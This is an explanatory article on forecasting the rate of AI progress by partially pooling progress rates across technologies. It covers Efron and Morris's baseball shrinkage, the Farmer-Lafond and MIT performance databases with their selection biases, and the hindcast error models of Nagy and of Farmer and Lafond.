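# Pooling progress rates across technologies to forecast artificial intelligence

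## What is partial pooling, and why apply it to AI's rate of progress?

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating many quantities of the same kind at once. The less data there is on one quantity, the more its estimate depends on data from the rest of the group. In technology forecasting, the quantity is how fast a product gets cheaper or better, and the group is other technologies with price or performance records, from transistors to beer.

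Artificial intelligence is hard to fit into such a group because it has improved much faster than most other technologies, but its record is short and its yearly figures vary widely. Extending AI's own trend for ten years relies heavily on a few data points, while assuming that AI will behave like the average technology ignores them. Partial pooling is a rule for choosing a forecast between these two. The Oxford Martin School's *Doyne Farmer* page describes a programme on forecasting technological change that covers both the energy transition and AI, including how quickly AI's capabilities improve.

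### One scale for every technology

Comparing AI with solar panels requires a common unit. The progress rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a technology's cost or performance, counted as positive when the technology improves. If a product's cost halves in a year, the logarithm of that cost falls by 0.69, so the progress rate is 0.69. The rate is the same if performance doubles at the same cost. For slow technologies, the progress rate is close to the ordinary yearly percentage change, but for fast ones the two differ widely.

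| Progress rate | Performance after one year | Fall in cost over one year | Time to double performance or halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | × 1.07 | 7% | 9.9 years |
| 0.35 | × 1.41 | 29% | 2 years |
| 0.50 | × 1.65 | 39% | 17 months |
| 1.10 | × 3.0 | 67% | 7.6 months |

The second row is Moore's law in its best-known form. Gordon Moore, later chief executive of Intel, published a projection in 1965 about the number of components on an integrated circuit, and it became famous as a doubling of transistor counts every two years. Other researchers then found roughly exponential improvement in hard drives, whose performance depends on different physics, and later in products that have nothing to do with computing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, study the resulting generalised Moore's law. With $p_0$ for the cost at the start, $p_t$ for the cost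 after $t$ years and $r$ for the progress rate, it reads

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{-rt}$$

Each technology has its own $r$. The law claims only that $r$ stays roughly steady over time.

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different regularity in 1936, after plotting the cost of building aeroplanes against the number built. Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production $x$:

$$p = a\,x^{-w}$$

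Here $a$ is the cost of the first unit and $w$ is the learning exponent. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by $2^{-w}$, so an exponent of 0.32 means a 20% fall per doubling. The two laws differ in what causes the fall (time in Moore's law, experience in Wright's law), but they are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by $g$ each year, Wright's law implies a steady progress rate of $w \times g$. With $w$ at 0.32 and $g$ at 0.30, that rate is about 0.10, and a plot of cost against time would look like Moore's law.

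Neither formula includes noise, but real records are noisy. Forecasters therefore describe a technology by its drift, the average yearly change in log cost, and its volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes around that average. DNA sequencing improves fastest in Farmer and Lafond's table, with a progress rate of 0.84, but its volatility is 0.83 and the series covers only thirteen years. Dividing the volatility by the square root of twelve, the number of yearly changes, gives a standard error of about 0.24 on the rate. A range of two standard errors either way runs from below 0.4 to above 1.3, or from halving the cost about every 23 months to halving it about every six. That range is probably too narrow, since the yearly changes tend to be positively correlated.

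Polyvinyl chloride, by contrast, has 23 years of data, a rate of 0.07 and a standard error near 0.01. Across the table, faster technologies are generally more volatile. The rate of a technology that attracts attention for its speed is therefore often hard to estimate precisely from its own record, which is the reason to look at other technologies as well.

### Eighteen batters in April

The standard illustration comes from baseball. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat that end in a hit. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their batting averages for the rest of the season.

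With no pooling, the forecast for each player is his own early figure, which is .400 for Roberto Clemente and .156 for Max Alvis. Complete pooling gives all 18 players the group average, .265. Partial pooling treats the players as members of a population with an average and a spread, estimates both from the data, and places each player somewhere between his own figure and the average. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, describes the two simpler methods as limits of partial pooling, which becomes complete pooling when the population's spread is zero and no pooling when the spread is infinite.

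How far each player's estimate should move toward the group average depends on how much of the observed variation luck could have produced. For a batter whose true average is .265, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about .066 over 45 at-bats. The 18 early averages had a standard deviation of about .070, so almost the whole gap between Clemente and Alvis could have been luck. Efron and Morris's method therefore moved every player's estimate about four-fifths of the way to the group average, an adjustment called shrinkage.

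Over the rest of the season, all eight players who had started above the average hit worse, and nine of the ten who had started below it hit better. For 15 of the 18, the shrunk estimate was closer to the player's later average than his early average was. The mean squared errors reported in Pericchi and Pérez (2011), *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, correspond to typical misses of .065 with no pooling, .037 with complete pooling and .035 with partial pooling.

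Partial pooling barely beat complete pooling for the batters, because their true abilities differed little compared with the luck in 45 at-bats. The gap between the progress rates of transistors and polyvinyl chloride, by contrast, is too large to be luck, and one common rate would forecast either poorly. In a group this varied, partial pooling should leave the well-measured rates nearly unchanged and mostly adjust the badly measured ones.

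Partial pooling moves noisy estimates further toward the group average than precise ones. The baseball data cannot show this because every player had the same number of at-bats, but a second example from Efron and Morris does. It covers toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, where the size of the blood sample varied widely. In one city, the tests found 29% more infections than the ages of the people tested would predict, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut that excess to 3.5%. Another city had an excess of 21% with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%, so it now ranked above the first city. A technology with a short and volatile record is like the first city, in that its measured rate gets little weight even if it is the highest in the group.

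Shrunk estimates fit existing data worse than unshrunk ones do, but they predict new data more reliably, as *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains in its chapter on these models. That makes them the better choice for forecasting.

### Exchangeability, or what the forecaster already knows

Clemente hit .346 for the rest of the season. The shrunk estimate for him was .290, which was .056 too low, while his early average was .054 too high. Efron and Morris, who knew from other years that he was an exceptionally good hitter, had deliberately included him as an extreme case, expecting their method to work badly for him. Efron later used the term "the Clemente problem" to describe how a method that improves the forecasts for a group as a whole can do badly for its most unusual member.

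Partial pooling assumes exchangeability. *Hierarchical Models*, which discusses the same batting data, defines a set of quantities as exchangeable if their joint probability distribution does not depend on how they are labeled. For example, if the players' names were covered before any of this season's results were in, the players would be exchangeable for a forecaster who would have no reason, on uncovering the names, to expect one player to do better than another. The forecaster may still be sure that some players are better than others. Clemente's name did carry information, so the assumption was false from the start for anyone who followed baseball.

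For AI, the assumption means that before looking at any AI data, we have no reason to expect AI to progress faster or slower than the other technologies in the group. Whether that is reasonable depends on the group, which statisticians and forecasters call the reference class. Choosing it can affect the forecast more than any later step. The four hardware series in Farmer and Lafond's table (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes) have an average progress rate of 0.47, while none of the chemicals exceeds 0.12. Pulling AI's estimated rate towards the hardware average is therefore a much milder correction than pulling it towards the rates for chemicals.

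An argument for treating AI differently from other technologies needs some ground other than its speed, such as the kind of technology it is or the resources going into it. An expert can explain why nearly any technology is special. Farmer and Lafond grant that each has its own causes, but they find that simple methods with no knowledge of those causes forecast reasonably well. What Efron and Morris knew about Clemente came from earlier seasons, independently of the 45 at-bats they were analyzing. A forecaster who exempts AI from shrinkage because its measured rate is so high uses the same evidence both to estimate the rate and to declare the estimate trustworthy. Forecasters also ask about AI partly because it has been fast, much as a fan in April asks about the player with the highest batting average, and the players at the top of Efron and Morris's list all fell back later.

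### Pooling the rates and pooling the errors

A forecast for AI can draw on other technologies in two ways. One is to pool the progress rates, as in the baseball example, which moves AI's estimated rate towards the group's. The other is to pool only the size of the forecast errors and leave every technology's estimated rate unchanged.

Farmer and Lafond do the second. They take a few years of one technology's costs, compute the drift from those years alone, extend it forward, and record how far the forecast missed. They repeat this hindcast from every possible starting year for each technology. Forecasts for transistors miss by more than forecasts for milk, so they divide each error by the technology's own estimated volatility and adjust for how far ahead the forecast looked. The adjusted errors from all the technologies follow roughly one common distribution, which a forecaster can use to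 set the width of the error band around any single forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, developed a method for making probabilistic forecasts of this kind from Wright's law.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The central forecast behind that figure uses only solar's own rate of progress, about 0.10 a year. They used data on other technologies to estimate how often trends like this have failed and by how much, but they did not adjust solar's rate towards the rates for other products, such as milk.

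Pooling errors also requires a weaker assumption than pooling rates. Technologies must scatter around their own trends in a similar way, but the trends themselves can differ. The method's success therefore does not show whether forecasters should shrink AI's estimated rate toward those of other technologies. They could accept every result on pooled errors and still extrapolate AI's own trend unadjusted, with a suitably wide band around it.

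Pooling progress rates as well as errors can greatly change a forecast. As an invented example, suppose that AI's own data give a progress rate of 1.10, that the group average is 0.10, and that partial pooling puts AI halfway between, at 0.60. A forecaster who pools only the errors keeps 1.10 as the central rate and expects a roughly 60,000-fold improvement over ten years, while one who also pools the rates uses 0.60 and expects about 400-fold.

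## How fast do technologies improve, and what do the databases leave out?

Partial pooling requires a group's average progress rate and the spread of rates between its technologies. A forecaster can get both from the online Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and his collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. Each series records one product's inflation-adjusted price or cost each year per unit, such as per transistor or per watt of solar capacity.

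Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered the data from research articles, government reports and market research. They accepted a series if its unit kept the same function throughout and it had cost and production figures for at least ten years, with no year missing. They needed the production figures because they were testing Wright's law against Moore's law. Sixty-two technologies qualified, with 10 to 39 years of data each.

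Farmer and Lafond needed only the costs. They removed some near-duplicates, added a few other datasets, including DNA sequencing, and ended up with 66 technologies. The series range from eight years for sorbitol, a sweetener, to 79 years for American milk. They then used a one-sided test at the 10% level to check whether each technology's average yearly change could plausibly be zero, and dropped the 13 for which it could.

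### Forty-eight slow technologies and five fast ones

| Technology | Years of data | Progress rate | Volatility | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 0.83 | Fast |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | Fast |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | Fast |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | Fast |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | Fast |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Typical |
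| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Typical |
| Polyvinyl chloride | 23 | 0.07 | 0.06 | Typical |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Typical |
| US milk | 79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Typical |
| US corn | 34 | 0.02 | 0.17 | Excluded |
| Crude oil | 23 | −0.01 | 0.07 | Excluded |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | −0.13 | 0.22 | Excluded |

Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept, 48 improve at 0.12 a year or less, and the other five improve at 0.36 or more. The median rate is 0.07, which halves a product's cost in about ten years. The five fastest technologies raise the average to 0.11.

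The spread depends on those five even more than the average does. The standard deviation of the 53 rates, calculated from Farmer and Lafond's table, is 0.15. Without DNA sequencing it is 0.12, and without any of the five it is 0.03. A technology improving at 1.10 a year, the rate in the invented example above, would be about six standard deviations above the average of all 53 technologies, and 37 above the average of the 48 slow ones. These figures don't translate into probabilities, because a bell curve fits the rates badly. A bell curve with an average of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would put almost a quarter of technologies below zero.

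### Faster technologies are more volatile

When Farmer and Lafond plotted each technology's volatility against its progress rate, the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{volatility} \approx 0.02 + 0.76 \times \text{progress rate}$$

The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87), but five points far from the rest can make a straight line look better than it is. The paper also fits a line to the logarithms of the two quantities, which is a useful check because it gives the slow technologies more weight. That fit has an R² of 0.73, and it makes volatility proportional to the rate raised to the power 0.72, so doubling the rate multiplies volatility by about 1.65.

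They knew of no reason to expect the link between faster improvement and larger fluctuations in advance. They suggest that investing in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, as investing in shares does, or that whatever makes a technology improve faster may also amplify its fluctuations.

For a technology improving at 1.10 a year, the straight line implies a volatility of about 0.86, and the logarithmic fit about 0.54. Ten years of data contain nine yearly changes, so the standard error on the rate would be between about 0.18 and 0.29, compared with about 0.02 for a typical chemical with a record of the same length. Both volatility estimates extrapolate beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data, and the gap between them is a reason not to rely heavily on the extrapolation.

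Part of the link may also come from the significance test, which slow, volatile technologies tend to fail. At US corn's rate of 0.02, the line predicts a volatility of 0.035, but corn's actual volatility is 0.17, nearly five times as high. Corn therefore fails the test and is not among the 53, while US milk, with the same rate and a volatility of 0.02, is included.

### Performance instead of cost

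A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has built a second collection, which measures what a technology can do. Benson and Magee (2015) describe the procedure in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*. For each technological domain, they choose a measure of its function that includes what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar power. They collect values of this measure over time and fit an exponential curve, whose growth constant is the progress rate.

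Magee, Basnet and colleagues applied this to 28 domains in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), a working paper that became a 2016 journal article. In all 28, the logarithm of performance followed a straight line over time closely enough to pass their statistical checks. When they replaced time with the number of patents as a measure of effort, fewer than half of the domains passed.

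Triulzi and Magee (2020) list the individual rates in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. The original 28 range from 0.031 for electric motors to 0.651 for optical telecommunication, and hybrid corn, added later, is slower still at 0.012. The 28 rates average 0.23, about twice the average in the cost data, and ten of them exceed 0.3. At the average rate, a technology would improve about threefold in ten years in the cost data and about tenfold in the MIT data. The spread is similar in the two collections, at 0.17 for MIT's, but it depends on a handful of cases only in the cost data.

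The MIT average is higher mainly because of the choice of technologies. MIT's list has many kinds of electronics and medical imaging but no bulk chemicals. Where the two collections cover roughly the same technology, the cost rate is usually higher.

| Technology | Cost rate, Farmer and Lafond | Performance rate, Triulzi and Magee | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.10 | 0.095 | Watts per dollar |
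| Wind | 0.04 | 0.092 | Watts per dollar |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.432 | Transistors per chip |
| Transistors and processors | 0.50 | 0.363 | Transistors per chip |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.319 | Megabits per cubic centimetre |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.293 | Base pairs per dollar |

Some of these gaps have a simple explanation. Storage density misses any fall in the cost of making a disk of a given size, so it understates how fast storage became cheaper. The gap for DNA sequencing is more troubling, because both rates are about cost but cover different periods. MIT's seven data points run from 1970 to 2004, whereas Farmer and Lafond's series begins in 2001. The rate of improvement almost tripled from the first series to the second, which is inconsistent with a law that assumes a constant rate for each technology. A forecaster in 2004 who had measured the long-run rate correctly would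 have been badly wrong about the next decade.

MIT's rates also depend on how the researchers build the measure. Their index for industrial 3D printing multiplies speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. Multiplying quantities adds their progress rates, so a measure that includes more dimensions tends to show faster progress. Five dimensions that each improve at about 0.075 a year would produce the published rate of 0.376, but a buyer who cared only about speed would see much slower progress.

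Two other features make the MIT rates less reliable than their good fits suggest. The 30 domains have only 398 observations in total, and fuel cells and 3D printing have five each. The rates also come only from record-breaking values, which can only rise, so a series slopes upward even if the typical product isn't improving. This inflates slow rates more than fast ones, which raises the average and narrows the spread.

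### Which technologies get measured

Neither collection is a random sample. Nagy and colleagues say they chose data based on availability, and the MIT researchers also looked for long series wherever they could find them. This favours standard goods sold in large volumes for decades, because somebody has a reason to publish their prices.

Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept, and they pull the average progress rate down. Their own average is about 0.065, compared with 0.23 for the other 14 technologies. Giving each of the six sectors in the data equal weight would raise the overall average from 0.11 to about 0.25, although one of those sectors, genomics, consists only of DNA sequencing. Having so many similar chemicals also makes the group look more uniform than technology in general. Even after near-duplicates were removed, low-density polyethylene and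 aluminium each appear twice under slightly different names.

Most of the chemical series stop at about the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, published in 1972. They end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of the raw material for many of these products, so later data would probably have lowered their measured rates of improvement.

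Nagy and colleagues argue that including many independent datasets helps make the biases random rather than systematic, so that they largely cancel out. This is a reasonable hope for copying errors or one badly kept series, but it does not work well for the chemicals, which share a source, a period and often a raw material. The 39 chemical series contain much less information about how technologies differ than 39 unrelated series would.

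Fame also affects which measures people use. The LessWrong post *Metric selection bias* argues that writers on scientific stagnation keep returning to Moore's law, which is well known because it was extraordinary. One of the post's alternatives, the cost of shipping a kilogram from New York to Los Angeles, would be a more ordinary choice. Any database of technologies would have included transistors and DNA sequencing. Selecting famous cases raises the average rate of improvement and, by adding cases at the top, widens the spread.

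What counts as a technology matters just as much. In separate work, Farmer, Lafond and other collaborators found that the prices of coal, oil, gas and more than a hundred minerals all changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. That limits their long-run progress rates to about 0.02 in either direction. Adding a hundred such cases, with rates of roughly zero, to the 66 technologies would cut the average to below 0.04 and the spread to about 0.10. Mining copper ore is a technology, even if few people would call the ore itself one, and the database already includes crude oil and primary aluminium.

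### Better products, failed products and the significance test

A cost series measures progress fully only if the unit stays the same, and it often changes. Television sets improved enormously, but the data recorded only their price. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades. Cost data miss these gains, so the measured average rate of improvement is too low. The spread in rates across technologies is probably too low as well, because electronics gained more in quality than milk or polyethylene did. However, coal and nuclear plants also became cleaner and safer, and in a cost series the expense of those improvements appears as a lack of progress.

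Farmer and Lafond accept the criticism. They write that correcting every unit would be prohibitively laborious, and that dropping every doubtful series would leave them with very little data. They argue that better units would very likely have improved their forecasts, so the accuracy they report is a lower bound. That is a good answer about forecast accuracy, but it does not show what the average rate would have been with better units.

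William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, raised a different problem in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, which first ran in *Nature* in March 2013. "History is written only about the victors," he said, and products that fail in the market never enter the data. The original database's ten-year minimum has much the same effect, since it excludes any product that disappears after six years. If failed technologies mostly improved slowly, leaving them out makes the average rate too high and the spread of rates too narrow. The size of the effect is unknown, because a technology can also fail while improving quickly if a rival improves faster.

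Nordhaus was mainly concerned with very young technologies, such as new energy sources that may never reach the market. His objection is weaker for a technology already in wide use, because the forecaster knows it has survived that far. But it still applies to some extent, because every series in the database comes from a product that lasted until the end of the record, while a forecast for the next ten years has to allow for the possibility that the technology stalls.

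The significance test removes slow technologies more directly. Farmer and Lafond applied it because they wanted to study technologies that are improving. Putting the 13 excluded cases back lowers the average from 0.11 to about 0.09. It hardly changes the overall spread, which comes mostly from the five fast technologies, but it raises the spread among the slow ones from about 0.03 to 0.04.

The test also raises the average a little because some technologies pass only when chance inflates their measured rates. With ten years of data and a volatility of 0.15, a technology passes only if its measured rate is above about 0.07, so one with a true rate of 0.04 passes only if chance makes it look nearly twice as fast as it is.

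Nuclear electricity is the most instructive of the excluded cases. Its cost rose by about 0.13 a year in the data, so it fails any test for improvement. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Nobody could have known beforehand to exclude nuclear power, and a forecaster choosing a group of promising technologies in 1970 would have included it. Leaving it out makes the group's progress look more dependable than it was. AI's improvement so far does not rule out a later reversal, so the excluded cases belong in the comparison.

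Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depend on which technologies they include. They drew 26 of the 53 at random, recalculated how forecast errors grow with time, and repeated this 10,000 times. The pattern held, which is good evidence that no small group of technologies is responsible for their results on forecast errors. It is much weaker evidence about the rates. Three-quarters of the sample is chemicals, so a random half will be about three-quarters chemicals too, and no half can include a technology that nobody measured. The spread of the rates would also have changed a great deal between draws, since about half the draws leave out DNA sequencing.

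The databases leave out most patented technology. Benson and Magee's 28 domains account for over 10% of US patents, which they consider a sufficient sample for general conclusions. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count more than 30 domains with reliable measurements, covering less than 15% of US patents. They add that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term improvement in some large fields, such as software and clinical medicine. Without those measurements, it is hard to say whether the gap raises or lowers the average rate. The gap is a problem for forecasting AI because both collections include technologies closely related to the chips AI runs on, but almost none closely related to its algorithms.

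## How accurate are forecasts built on many technologies at once?

Hindcasts can show how far a forecast is likely to miss, even if the technologies in a database aren't representative of technology in general. Nagy and colleagues built their database for such a test. They took six laws that other researchers had proposed for how a technology's cost falls, and checked how well each would have predicted costs now on record.

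### Six laws and their errors

| Law | Cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the year before | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
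| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Good fit to past data, large forecast errors |

For every technology and every possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted each of six laws to the earlier data by least squares, extended it to every later year, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. The Nordhaus model, which uses both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors, a sign of overfitting. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a regression on both cannot easily separate their effects. Nagy and colleagues dropped that model and compared the other five on 37,745 errors.

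The errors grew with the forecast horizon, the number of years between the forecast date and the target year. Nagy and colleagues expressed each error as a power of ten and found that the square root of the exponent grew roughly in a straight line, starting between 0.16 and 0.19 and rising by about 0.025 with each year of the horizon. This corresponds to a typical miss of about 10% one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty.

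Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, by a small margin. Moore's law lost accuracy faster as the horizon lengthened, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's law, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale alone, was significantly less accurate at short horizons, so cumulative production contains some information that annual production lacks. It wasn't much worse, though, and Nagy and colleagues conclude that economies of scale probably matter too.

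Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how predictable a technology is than from choosing the right law. The costs of beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

To estimate these differences, Nagy and colleagues gave each technology its own initial error and growth in error, but treated the 62 pairs as draws from one two-dimensional bell curve. Their model needed 16 parameters, compared with 620 for fitting every technology and law separately. It partially pools the sizes of the errors but not the progress rates.

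### Why time and experience forecast almost equally well

When cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law implies a steady progress rate, so its forecasts look like those of Moore's law. Sahal had pointed out in 1979 that the reverse also holds. If cost falls at a progress rate $r$ while cumulative production $x$ grows from $x_0$ at a rate $g$, the time since the start is $t = \ln(x/x_0)/g$. Putting this into Moore's law gives

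$$p = p_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-r/g}$$

This is Wright's law with a learning exponent of $w = r/g$.

Nagy and colleagues checked this by measuring all three quantities separately for each technology. The measured exponents clustered tightly around $r/g$. Lafond and colleagues later confirmed the result using yearly changes instead of trend lines. In their data, $r/g$ for transistors is 0.86 and the measured exponent is 0.85, while for solar modules both are 0.38. The match is looser for laser diodes (0.36 and 0.27) because their production growth varied enormously from year to year.

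The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about what makes costs fall. If solar production suddenly grew faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same pace as before under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few such cases to distinguish between the two laws. They still suspect that Moore's law would do significantly worse over long periods, partly because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over several decades.

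The Second World War offers a better test, because military demand pushed up production for reasons unrelated to cost. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), a study of that period found that stimulating demand lowered prices, as Wright's law implies, but an overall exponential trend predicted prices about equally well. The 2026 paper uses Moore's law for its main forecasts because Wright's law would also require a scenario for future production.

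Production can't grow exponentially for ever. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Each grew slowly, then rapidly, and then levelled off, and the curves had very similar shapes. Hindcasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when they started at 5% diffusion and ran for decades. But the sample included only technologies that went on to mature, and a forecaster can't know in advance which ones will. If a technology does follow such a curve, growth in its cumulative production eventually slows. Under Wright's law its progress then slows too, whereas under Moore's law it continues at the same rate.

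### From a random walk to an error law

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through all the past data, so their forecasts start from the line, which can be some way from the latest cost. Recent solar prices were above the line, for example, and their forecast for solar electricity drops sharply in its first year. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's change is the sum of a constant drift and a random shock:

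$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the drift and $n_t$ is a shock whose standard deviation is the volatility $K$. When a technology's cost is falling, the drift is negative and equal in size to the progress rate. A shock that raises cost by 10% leaves every later cost 10% higher than it would otherwise be. If costs instead varied around a fixed trend line, a shock would affect only that year's cost.

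The forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes by taking their average:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The costs in between cancel out, so only the oldest and latest costs in the window matter. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the forecaster adds $\hat{\mu}\tau$ to the latest log cost. The actual log cost will be the latest one plus $\mu\tau$ and all the shocks that occur in the meantime. The forecast error is the difference:

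$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The term on the left comes from misestimating the drift, and the sum on the right comes from future shocks. Since $\hat{\mu}$ is an average of $m$ independent changes, its variance is $K^2/m$, and extending it over $\tau$ years multiplies that variance by $\tau^2$. The future shocks add a variance of $K^2$ each, or $\tau K^2$ in total. The drift estimate depends only on past shocks, so the two parts are independent and their variances add up:

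$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The parts of the forecast error are equal when the forecast reaches as many years ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, the misestimated drift causes most of the error. The table shows the standard deviation of the error as a multiple of the technology's yearly volatility.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
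|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

A 20-year forecast based on five past changes therefore has a standard deviation ten times the yearly volatility. One standard deviation is a factor of 1.8 in either direction for polyvinyl chloride, which has a volatility of 0.06, and a factor of 11 for transistors, which have a volatility of 0.24.

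Dividing each error by $K\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}$ removes these differences. The scaled errors of a one-year forecast for milk and a 20-year forecast for transistors then come from the same distribution, so a forecaster can pool them. But the forecaster has to estimate the volatility from the same $m$ changes, and the estimate will sometimes be too low by chance. The scaled errors therefore follow a Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, which is wider than a bell curve. With five changes, 95% of scaled errors should fall within 2.8 of zero, compared with 2.0 on a bell curve.

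### Shocks that carry over

The derivation assumes that a shock in one year has no bearing on the next. That is often untrue of cost data. Many of the series report an average over each year, and averaging a random walk in this way makes neighbouring changes correlated even when the underlying shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore add an autocorrelation parameter, $\theta$, which carries part of each shock over into the following year:

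$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

If $\theta$ is 0.63, a new shock that raises log cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year. The central forecast stays the same as before, but the variance of its error changes. With $A$ as shorthand for $\tau + \tau^2/m$, it becomes

$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left[A + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(A - \frac{A}{m} - 1\right)\right]$$

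Setting $\theta$ to zero recovers the earlier formula. For long records and distant horizons, a $\theta$ of 0.63 nearly doubles the variance. Farmer and Lafond also tried using the carried-over shocks to improve the central forecast, but this reduced errors by only a few percent.

One technology's record is usually too short to estimate its own $\theta$. When Farmer and Lafond tried, eight of the 53 estimates were at or very near the extremes of −1 and 1, and the other 45 averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.35. They therefore used complete pooling, giving every technology the same $\theta$. They expect the true value to differ between technologies, but individual estimates are mostly noise, so a shared value gives better forecasts even though it is somewhat wrong for each technology.

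### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond used windows of only five yearly changes, because short windows leave more years to forecast. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for the 53 technologies that had passed their test for improvement.

That number overstates the amount of independent evidence. Forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, and long series produce far more forecasts than short ones. American milk accounts for about a fifth of the forecasts, and milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors and memory chips together account for about half. Only nine of the series are long enough for a 20-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference. To allow for the overlap between forecasts, they simulated thousands of databases with series as long as the real ones. They ran the same hindcasts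 on these to estimate how much the errors would vary by chance if the model were correct.

The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. With no autocorrelation ($\theta = 0$), however, the predicted squared errors were only about half the size of the real ones, so the simulations clearly rejected that value. A $\theta$ of 0.25, a weighted average of the individual estimates, was still too low, but 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. Farmer and Lafond also compared the scaled errors with the Student t distribution, and 0.63 passed this test (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21) while 0.25 failed (0.001 to 0.011).

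Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match these same errors, so the agreement in overall size does not test the model. Better evidence for the model is that a single value works at 20 different horizons and that the scaled errors have close to the predicted distribution. They point out that short series give poor estimates of $\theta$, which may fully explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.63. But the higher value may also compensate for something the model omits, such as drifts that change over time.

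Longer windows gave better forecasts. When Farmer and Lafond increased the window from four yearly changes to 16, the errors fell by about as much as they would if each technology's drift stayed constant. If drifts often changed a lot, older data would have made the forecasts worse. The result supports using a technology's whole record. It also means that a technology with a short record will have larger forecast errors, whatever method the forecaster uses to fit its trend.

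The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies have enough data to test this. Even with an average bias near zero, unpooled rates may not be the best ones to use, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, forecasts could be too optimistic when based on unusually fast recent progress and too pessimistic when based on unusually slow progress. Pulling both rates towards the middle would then improve both forecasts.

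### How structural breaks enter the errors

A structural break is a lasting change in a trend. For example, the cost of building coal power plants fell for much of the 20th century and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their series. Their model has no term for breaks, but the errors measured in the hindcasts include those caused by breaks.

Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year until 1990 and then stops improving. A forecast made in 1990 extends the old drift, so its error will be large relative to the volatility estimated before the break. Pooling this scaled error with the others raises the value of $\theta$ needed to match them. The final error band therefore allows for breaks, based on how common and how large they were in the 53 series. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting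 impossible.

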